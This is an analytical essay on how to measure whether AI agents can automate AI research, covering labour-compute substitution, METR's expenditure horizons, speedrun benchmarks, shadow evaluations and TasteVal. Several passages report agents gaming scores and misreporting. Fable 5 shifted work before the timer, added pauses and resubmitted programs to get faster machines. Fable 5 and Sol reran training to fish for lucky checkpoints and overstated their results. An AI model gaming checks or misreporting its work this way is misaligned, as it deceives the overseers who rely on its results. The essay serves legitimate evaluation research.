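Suppose compute is fixed, and compute and labour have equal weights in a CES production function. Doubling labour then multiplies output by 1.33 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 1.41 if it is 1. These outputs are only 6% apart, although adding labour can raise progress only to a ceiling in the first case and without limit in the second. Telling the two cases apart would take over a thousand teams in each group, and more if researchers crowd each other. If λ, the exponent on combined research input, is 0.5, the difference halves on a log scale and the number of teams needed quadruples. Without crowding, a hundredfold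 increase in labour multiplies output by about 2, 10 and 30 for elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2, and a handful of teams would be enough to tell these cases apart.

A company can't give a ten-person team a thousand researchers, but it could cut the team's compute to a hundredth instead. In the CES model, this gives the same ratio of compute to labour as multiplying the labour by a hundred. The team's output should fall to about 2%, 10% or 30% of normal, depending on the hypothesis, so the cut would distinguish the hypotheses just as well and use less compute. However, the team could no longer run any large experiments, while a team with a hundred times the labour and its full compute could still run a few. If large experiments matter, the cut would therefore exaggerate the bottleneck.

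The formula also assumes that σ stays constant, and nobody knows whether it does. Extra researchers might save a lot of compute at first by designing better experiments, but thousands more might find nothing left to save. An experiment could test whether σ changes by giving groups different ratios of labour to compute, say 2, 10 and 100 times the usual one. A precise estimate from only doubling labour would be almost no help in predicting an intelligence explosion. The higher ratios would also make it easy to distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates of σ.

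### Asking research managers

Cunningham and colleagues propose a much cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. These questions match the groups in the ideal trial, and a company could collect the answers in an afternoon.

Managers would have to answer with implausible precision, though. If a manager expects a 1.4-fold gain from doubling either input and a twofold gain from doubling both, then with equal weights σ is about 0.86, and unlimited labour could speed up research about 60-fold. If the manager rounds 1.4 up to 1.5, the same formula implies that labour and compute are perfect substitutes. Asking about a hundredfold change would separate the hypotheses better, but no manager has experience of one. Most have only seen staff and chips grow together, so their intuitions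 may have the same problem as the historical data.

Earlier surveys show how hard such questions are to answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They thought progress would have slowed most with a smaller fall in the price of computing, and least with half the researcher effort or algorithmic progress. But far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. The survey also changed only one input at a time, so its answers can't show whether one input can substitute for another.

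An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), asked about unlimited compute, and 51.2% of participants expected it to at least double the rate of progress. Asking about such an extreme change is better in principle, because the hypotheses differ more in what they predict. With equal weights on compute and labour, expecting less than a doubling implies a σ below 0.5. But the question tests how much a shortage of labour would limit progress, whereas in a software intelligence explosion labour would be abundant relative to compute.

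Managers' forecasts would be more useful if the company checked them. Teams often gain or lose staff and chips, so the company could record managers' predictions before each change and compare them with what happened. This would show whose forecasts are reliable, but randomised experiments would still be needed.

### AI agents as the labour

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI agents in place of human teams. In *TasteVal*, an average run cost $9,123 with a human expert and $282 with the best AI model. At those prices, two groups of 1,150 would cost about $21 million with people and $650,000 with agents. Experimenters could also wipe agents' memory between attempts or run fifty copies of the same worker, which would be impossible with employees. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for research agents, already lets experimenters vary the total budget while holding everything else constant.

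Copies of an agent produce very different results. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested six combinations of agent software and model, with 52 runs of each. The typical spread between identical runs was slightly larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. When two agents using the same model were compared on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28–44% of the time. The seven highest scores all came from runs that had broken the task's rules on using data. Researchers running a trial that rewards rare successes would have to check carefully that those successes are genuine.

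None of the existing studies with agents randomises labour and compute independently, but several vary at least one of them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system with one, four and eight GPUs. After 24 hours, it beat 56.8%, 71.2% and 71.8% of human entrants respectively, so going from four GPUs to eight added almost nothing. Each GPU had its own agent, so the experiment measured the effect of raising labour and compute together. Separating their effects would require varying one without the other, for instance by having eight agents share one GPU.

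They also compared two models on the same eight GPUs, which comes closer to changing labour alone. The system beat 71.7% of entrants after three hours with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but took 24 hours to reach 71.8% with the older Gemini 3.0 Pro. Better AI labour cut the compute needed to reach that level by about seven eighths. This is evidence that ability can replace experiments when the problems are small. The evidence might be weaker than it looks, because the contests are public and a newer model may know more of the winning solutions.

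Jaffe and Sherburn varied the amount of thinking more directly. In their benchmark, one AI model designs experiments and a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code on a single H100, a data-centre GPU. Each run gets 40 hours of GPU time, but the first model can think for any length of time between experiments, within a limit of 120 hours in total. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 on six tasks at three levels of reasoning effort, then in a version that had to keep thinking until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or its current experiment had finished. Compute efficiency rose at every step. The last version was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at maximum effort, at a 53% higher total cost.

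The 95% interval for that last gain, of 1.38-fold, runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain at all. Even if the gain is real, it saves less than $30 of GPU time per run, while the extra thinking cost very roughly $140. The trade could still be worthwhile for a frontier company, whose experiments cost far more than the reasoning behind them. When the model had to think longer, it also wrote down numerical predictions before experiments, set criteria for stopping them early and read more widely. Some of the gain may therefore come from better habits, whose benefits could reach their limit sooner than those of more labour.

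### Freedom to spend, and how much agents spend

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use a compute budget well when they can divide it freely. Normally, an agent could test its method for training a language model in three full runs, each training a model with 345 million parameters. In this experiment, it could instead use the compute from the first two runs for up to 20 tests of its choice, on models with 51 to 345 million parameters. The experiment covered five agent models and five tasks.

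Performance generally fell. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used more of the budget, and used it faster, but still did worse. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the judgement to choose informative experiments. Misleading results from the smallest models could also have contributed. The experiment gave agents greater freedom rather than a larger budget, so it is better evidence of how they allocate compute than of how much extra compute would help.

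The finding may already be out of date. *TasteVal* also leaves the researcher to decide how to use a fixed budget, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the compute. Better models also keep benefiting from compute for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5 runs improved after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1 runs. An estimate of the returns to compute based on one generation of agents may therefore be too low for the next.

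In the flight-delay study, runs that used more computing time scored higher. Within the six combinations of agent and model, the rank correlation between the share of the budget used and the final score was +0.55 across 312 runs, with a 95% interval from +0.45 to +0.63. The relationship was positive in all six. But Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka don't claim that the extra compute caused the higher scores, since an agent whose search is going well may carry on for longer. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed the full 40 experiments allowed, because the agents chose methods that took less computing time.

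The correlation fell to +0.29 among runs that used more than half the budget, and to +0.12, indistinguishable from zero, among those that used more than three quarters. This could mean diminishing returns, although correlations also tend to shrink when the data cover a narrower range. Assigning budgets at random would settle the question. With the smaller models, a run cost between $0.45 and $1.34 at list prices, so several hundred runs would cost a few hundred dollars.

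### From today's agents to other researchers

Results with AI agents transfer poorly to human teams, partly because the two use compute and labour in such different proportions. GPU time made up only about 1% of the cost of a human run in *TasteVal*, but 91% of the roughly $11,800 cost of *Athanor* (2026), a four-day research campaign by AI agents. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of compute's share at OpenAI lies between the two. Unless σ is exactly 1, the effect of extra labour or compute depends on these proportions, so a result from one setting can't simply be applied to another.

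Agents also waste compute in ways that people may not. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) found that unaided agents spent only 52% of their GPU time on work the answer needed, and left the GPUs idle for 26%. Telling them to work faster didn't fix this, but a combination of prompts and control software cut the extra time they took to reach the answer by over 80%. If an agent wastes half its budget, an experiment that doubles the budget partly measures how well someone has organised the agent. In *TasteVal*, the strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance before they trusted an improvement, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

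AI agents are in one respect better subjects than people for studying an explosion, since AI systems would supply most or all of the labour. Fifty copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, and only a trial with agents would capture that kind of crowding. But present agents are a poor guide to the much better ones that would drive an explosion. Present tasks are also small and tidy, whereas frontier research often lacks a clear score and its experiments use far more than one GPU. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

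A single estimate of σ from such a trial would therefore deserve little trust, but a series of estimates could be very informative. Experimenters could vary the number of agents and the compute budget independently, each by a factor of a hundred or more, and repeat the trial with each new generation of models. The case for a compute bottleneck would weaken if better models consistently needed less compute for the same gain, including on larger training runs, and strengthen if extra agents stopped helping at about the same point in every generation. Testing a small group of human experts with different compute budgets would help show which results also apply to people.

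## AI agents tested on measurable training problems

Some problems in AI research have a numerical goal, such as training a model to a given loss in less time, so an agent and a human expert can start from the same code and have their scores compared. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) contains seven such tasks, including speeding up a GPU program and fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions. Every participant got starting code, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs and a way to score progress. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, and the agents ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

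With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32-hour human score is the best of several eight-hour attempts by different people, so part of the human lead comes from differences between experts rather than from one person's ability to keep improving a solution. Agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, though both models found a faster GPU program than any of the nine experts who tried.

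Those models are long out of date, but the crossover still shows that any comparison between agents and people has to specify a budget. Hours are an awkward unit for that budget, because an hour of an agent's work costs much less than an hour of an expert's, and either may use expensive GPUs.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring the crossover between agents and humans in dollars. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, the human would achieve more for the same money. To find the horizon, METR plots improvement against spending for both and looks for where the curves cross.

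METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on eight H100 GPUs. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds between May 2024 and March 2026. The contest resembles small-scale pretraining and has a single score, and checking a result takes little compute because each training run is so short. Progress has come in many small steps rather than occasional breakthroughs, which makes it much easier to estimate what an improvement usually costs.

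For the human curve, METR asked two prolific contributors how long they had spent on six of their records. They estimated 142 hours for a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. For the same six records, the model's total was 37% below theirs, so METR scaled up all the model's estimates to match. The scaled estimates came to about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR ignored the contributors' GPU costs because they were small. One contributor spent about $3,000 over 18 records.

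The $2,500 estimate is probably too low because it leaves out about 500 further hours that the same contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported per record.

For the agent curve, METR ran six models once each, for up to five days and about $10,000 in inference and GPU time. Each run started from a record set in March 2026. METR then re-ran each apparent improvement more than 40 times and counted only the gains that held up. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gained nothing, so their horizons are $0. The other four horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. Its full run made training about 1.5% faster, while people would have made it about 4% faster for the same $10,000.

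Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the agents used them inefficiently, since they always had 32 GPUs available. It expects a better setup to lower the costs without dramatically changing the horizons or the largest speed-up. The assumed cost of human labour makes a much bigger difference, as the table shows. The speed-ups are the horizons divided by the human cost per 1%.

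| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speed-up at the horizon | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speed-up at the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR argues that the speed-up at the crossing should be more stable than the dollar figure. The table supports this, but the speed-up is nearly constant only between $2,500 and $10,000, where the agents' curves are almost flat. Between $1,000 and $2,500, Opus 4.8's speed-up rises about 11-fold and its horizon about 27-fold. Since METR probably underestimated human labour, the lower two rows are more relevant. They suggest that the speed-up of about 1% is more reliable than any of the horizons.

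### Why a second run buys less

An agent that outperforms a person at $1,000 might seem worth running again for another $1,000. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why the second run can be a bad buy. In their model, possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only the share λ that hangs low enough. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples, then

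share of apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which the agent and the person can both pick, and the second covers the high ones. Suppose the agent can reach a fifth of the apples and picks those ten times as fast per dollar as a person does. If r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1 per $1,000, each working alone from a full tree would pick the following shares.

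| Spending | Agent alone | Person alone |
|---|---|---|
| First $1,000 | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| Second $1,000 | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 100% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $1,850. But a company should switch to people after spending about $810 on the agent, because each extra dollar then buys more from a person. Using the agent up to that point saves about $370 compared with paying people to pick the same apples. METR considers this saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value than the horizon, but harder to estimate.

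In the apple-picking model, each new agent produces a one-time jump in progress, after which people continue at their old proportional rate until a better agent arrives. Most growth models imply instead that better AI speeds up progress permanently. Earlier human work removes low and high apples in the same proportion, so it doesn't change how the agent compares with people, but earlier work by agents does because it removes only low ones. METR's starting record already included at least one AI contribution, so its horizons may be too short for a problem that no agent has worked on.

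Cunningham and Shetty also consider a case in which the improvements agents find make the next generation of agents more capable. Agents can then sustain progress without people only if enough improvements lie just beyond their current abilities. Each doubling of their time horizon must lead to improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon. That depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered, which nobody knows.

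The most questionable assumption in Cunningham and Shetty's model is that each agent has a fixed reach. In METR's runs, the gains of the newer AI models kept growing roughly with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars, so returns were diminishing but had not yet hit a ceiling. Human discoveries can also bring new improvements within an agent's reach, for example when a new architecture has new settings to tune. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge this but leave it out of the model.

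### What agents have found

Whether agents find only easy improvements depends partly on the kind of ideas they produce. In April 2026, METR classified all 77 NanoGPT speedrun records to date by how non-obvious each idea was and where it came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it a further 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the speedrun a further 1.6 times. Of the total 31-fold speedup, shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a factor of about 21, and deep ideas and breakthroughs such as the Muon optimiser accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

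The official history credits AI agents with four records, each shared with a human. METR rated all four as shallow to moderate, and none as invented. But one agent, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR cautions that four records are too few for conclusions, and that four recent human records picked at random would look much the same. The history also omits failed attempts and the amount of compute the agents used.

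The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made in the expenditure study, and would accept those that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model found by timing the steps of its own training runs. Much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less likely to help with other models. *Athanor* reports a similar limit in post-training, where a lack of diverse ideas held the agents back, most clearly once they could run experiments smoothly.

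Simple imports are running out in the speedrun. By METR's rough estimates, an imported idea took people about two hours per 1% of speed-up, and an invented one took about eight times as long. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. An agent that only imports and tunes would therefore have looked far more impressive in the speedrun in 2024 than it does now.

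### Newer models

The models in METR's expenditure study are no longer the best available. The company Prime Intellect has tested newer ones on another version of the speedrun, in which contestants may change only the optimiser and closely related settings, and are scored on the number of training steps rather than the time. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) describes this version as closer to research because the aim is to find the best method rather than the fastest program.

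Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports 153 runs by 18 models. Each run used eight H200 GPUs, had no internet access, and started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. The table gives some of the results that Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists for each model's best run.

| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours | Fewest steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days |
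|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, which had the longest horizon in METR's study. It kept improving for over a week, so newer models may have a much higher ceiling than METR's results suggest. But part of its lead over Opus 5 comes from its longer run. After 24 hours the two models were 35 steps apart, less than the typical difference of 54 steps between two runs of the same model. The share of the gap closed may also overstate how much human work an agent could replace, since the last steps are probably the hardest to remove.

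None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and almost all the models found the same successful ideas. They differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single test or after a bug in their own code. The best models retested failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed, and removed earlier changes that no longer helped. When Fable 5 could find no more gains from single changes, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

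Fable 5 did bring a new idea to a different contest, which measures how quickly a program can train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. It cut the record by 7.6%, from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, by starting the training on shrunken images. This technique was common in other image contests but new to this one. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to beat the record. Opus 4.8 had listed the technique as a possibility, but mistakenly treated it as already in use by the fastest programs.

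Two developers have reported further gains. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated research system achieved state-of-the-art results in small-model training speed and two other areas. Such announcements tend to cover only successes, so it is hard to estimate an average result from them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a version of the speedrun that uses one H100 and scores agents by the share of the original training time they remove. The best human solution scores 72%, meaning it trains 3.6 times as fast as the starting program. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

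### When a better score isn't progress

An agent that tries many changes and keeps the one with the best measurement will seem to make progress even if none of its changes works. Among 100 useless changes, the luckiest will on average look better by about 2.5 times the measurement's standard error. This happened with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 in METR's study, where their scores improved during the runs but their final programs were no faster than the original when METR measured them again. Prime Intellect guarded against this by requiring eight training runs whose average loss beat the target by a margin, so a useless change had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

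Repeating the training runs doesn't remove the randomness of the agent itself. *Prime Agent* (2026) found that the choice of harness, the software through which a model works, had little effect on speedrun records compared with the noise. Kimi K3's best results with two different harnesses were 44 steps apart, a difference that could easily be chance. METR ran each model only once, so its ranking of Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5 could also be chance.

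Models may also have memorized the answers. METR first started its agents from a record set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had introduced two records later. METR discarded those runs, moved the starting point to March 2026 and checked that none of the models could name later records. This rules out copying from the contest's later history, but the ideas could still come from published papers.

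Access to other people's work can matter as much as memory. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both beat the human record of 2,990 steps in the optimiser contest, and Opus 4.7 reached 2,930. In August, without the internet, GPT-5.5's best result was 3,234 steps. The May agents also had far more compute, about 14,000 GPU-hours between them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by explicitly testing whether agents can reproduce known improvements. In each of its 19 tasks, the agent gets the previous record's code, sometimes with hints about the next improvement. A good score is evidence that an agent can implement an idea, but not that it could have found the idea itself.

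Gaming of the score is a particular problem with capable agents. In the CIFAR-10 contest, the automatic score showed a 22% improvement for Fable 5 by the end of its runs, but without the gaming its best run achieved 7.6%. In that run, Fable 5 moved part of the work to before the clock started and added a 60-second pause to let the GPU cool down. In other runs, it repeatedly submitted near-identical copies of a program to try to get a faster machine. It often used such tricks when it had run out of real improvements and the software prompted it to continue.

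Testers can prevent much of this cheating. METR keeps the clock and the loss calculation in files that the agent can't edit, and Prime Intellect found no cheating in hundreds of hourly audit reports after it tightened its rules. But removing gamed results can leave too little data. When METR (2026) discarded cheating attempts from its time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol, it lost all data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR didn't consider it a robust measurement.

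Developers can also train a model on the contest itself. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses the NanoGPT speedrun as a training task and gives the agent past record programs to start from. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train on it. METR is inconsistent about how such training would bias its results. It warns that the training would make an agent look too good at first, but also that it would make the expenditure horizon too short. Testing on several unrelated problems would help, because a developer is less likely to have trained on all of them.

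Even a genuine gain may be of little use at frontier scale. OpenAI cautions that success on its NanoGPT test doesn't show that a model can design and run frontier-scale pretraining. A speedrun agent can check an idea in minutes, but checking one on a frontier model may take millions of dollars of compute. The difference is smaller for work that is still cheap to test at frontier scale, such as optimising GPU programs. Cunningham and Shetty cite Google's report that its coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up a key program used in training Gemini by 23%. So agents can improve production systems, but good results on quick tests are weak evidence of how well they would do research that requires slow tests.

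### Which part of the growth condition this informs

These tests mainly help estimate how research effort responds to capability, one of the three terms in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. If successive models work on the same problem, each model's gain can be converted into the human labour needed to match it. METR's central estimate is zero hours for Opus 4.1 and about 22 hours for Opus 4.8. The human contributors cut training time by 57% between January 2025 and April 2026, so Opus 4.8's gain of 1.5% equals about eight days of progress at their average pace.

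These figures can't go directly into the growth condition. They cover only agents working alone. A researcher who chooses the direction and leaves the tuning to an agent might gain much more than either would separately. A company can also use its agents on many problems, and a small one-time gain on each could add up. If the apple-picking model is right, the important quantities are the size of the jump each new model brings and the time between models.

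In METR's human data, the labour needed for a 1% speed-up stayed about the same while training became twice as fast. In the Jones law, that means β is close to zero, so ideas were not getting harder to find and the returns to research, r, would be extremely large. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The evidence is also weak, because most of the hours are a language model's guesses, and those guesses don't correlate with the size of the speed-up. The two contributors said that good ideas were becoming scarcer but that their own tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. Constant labour per improvement could therefore hide falling returns, which would appear once the researchers stopped getting better.

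## AI agents tested on open-ended research

When an agent tries to shorten a training run, someone else has already chosen the goal and written the program that measures improvement. Much of AI research starts without either. Researchers have to choose which hypotheses to test, decide what evidence would settle the question and notice when an approach has failed. It's harder to test agents on this kind of work, mainly because someone has to judge the result.

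Some developers have had conference reviewers judge papers written by their agents. The company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply and report only the successes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives these reasons for trying a different method, which it calls shadow evaluation.

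### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

The team, from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about splitting a language model's "persona" into separate traits and controlling them by changing the model's weights. The other is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when TabPFN becomes less accurate on new data, before the correct answers are known.

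Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had a virtual machine, access to the open web, $3,000 of API credit and further credit for GPUs. The original deadline was five days, but the team added a sixth because both agents had handed in drafts that their own reviewing process rated "weak reject".

The authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and found the writing very hard to follow, but liked the literature reviews and a few minor findings. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing crashed GPU machines. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran them. The agents did better on engineering than most of the team's collaborators had predicted, since 9 of the 11 who answered the question had expected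 an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

### What went wrong in the logs

The agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with. The problems began when early tests went badly. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. Although it had more than 100 hours left, it never returned to any of them or tried a new one. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

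The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, though they listed serious faults alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. They also spent less than half of their API credit. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

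Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to a lack of judgement and creativity. Some coauthors instead think the agents reasoned badly or became locked into early beliefs. The distinction matters for forecasting because better software around the model might stop an agent from giving up early but is less likely to supply missing ideas.

The researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software, which sent the agent back to work if it stopped early. With this setup, the agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, whereas the first agent had left money unspent. Most of the budget went to trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the best candidate at a larger scale. The agent used more realistic data than the first one but still made no new contribution.

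### How far to trust two rejections

Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. Before the experiment, the median collaborator gave an agent a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". If that estimate were right and the two attempts were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. The very low scores and the similar failures in the logs are more informative than the number of failures.

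The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also coauthors of the study, and some of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all of this. Such biases could easily lead a grader to reject a borderline paper. They are unlikely to explain these rejections entirely, since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, but a grader with less stake in the result might have given slightly higher scores.

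A more serious gap is that nobody gave a human researcher the same six days and budget. The original researchers had months and far more GPU time, so the scores show that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not whether a person would have done better in a week.

Opus 4.8 is also no longer among the best models. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test the stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. There is some evidence that newer models still have similar weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. In Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some OpenAI researchers also complain that agents lack research taste.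 Neither source repeats the shadow evaluation, so it is unclear how much better the latest models would do on it.

A larger sample would need a grading method that takes less work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) sets 15 open problems based on scientific papers. An AI judge grades the agent with two checklists, one drawn from the scientist's conditions for success on each problem and the other on whether the agent's conduct makes the results credible. Because the scientist decides in advance which faults matter, the judge relies less on its own judgment than the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations did. However, a checklist may miss a good type of answer that the scientist didn't expect.

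### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, avoided the need for a grader by using a problem that people had already solved. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results. Epoch asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to each invent a training method that would beat a strong existing baseline, using 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. It compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

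On a generous reading, Sol's best method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of this kind, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The numerical target in Epoch's test may have encouraged gaming, but this is only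 a guess because the two studies used mostly different models.

Knowing about the published method didn't enable the agents to match its results either. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released during the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. This complicates the conclusion from the shadow evaluations that agents can do the engineering but lack judgement. Even when someone else supplies the idea, making a new training method work takes a lot of judgement about which details matter and why a run has failed.

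InnovationEval covers only one method so far, and its standard is high. Researchers publish the methods that worked, so SDPO is a selected success, and a typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have found nothing. The 15% figure is therefore relative to a good published result, which makes it useful for judging full automation but little help in comparing the agents with an average researcher.

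### Research taste as a measured quantity

*TasteVal*, a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, compares AI models with people on the same terms. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* supplies the problem and measures the other two skills. The same coding agent carries out every experiment, so a better programmer has no direct advantage.

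The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert on a task reaches their final score after 40 GPU-hours and a model reaches the same score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. These are the results for four of the 20 models, averaged across tasks, with the best expert attempt on each task set to 1.

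| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven of the eight tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 4.8 nearly matched the best experts on *TasteVal*, but its two papers in the shadow evaluations scored 2 and 1 out of 6. So the type of task matters a great deal. In *TasteVal*, the model never has to decide what would count as an answer, and it gets a reliable score after each submission.

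Hiding the scoring method made the tasks somewhat more like the shadow evaluations and roughly halved Opus 5.0's multiplier. The older Opus 4.5's multiplier fell by a similar proportion. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. The experts never attempted the tasks with the scoring method hidden, so nobody knows whether their performance would have fallen as much.

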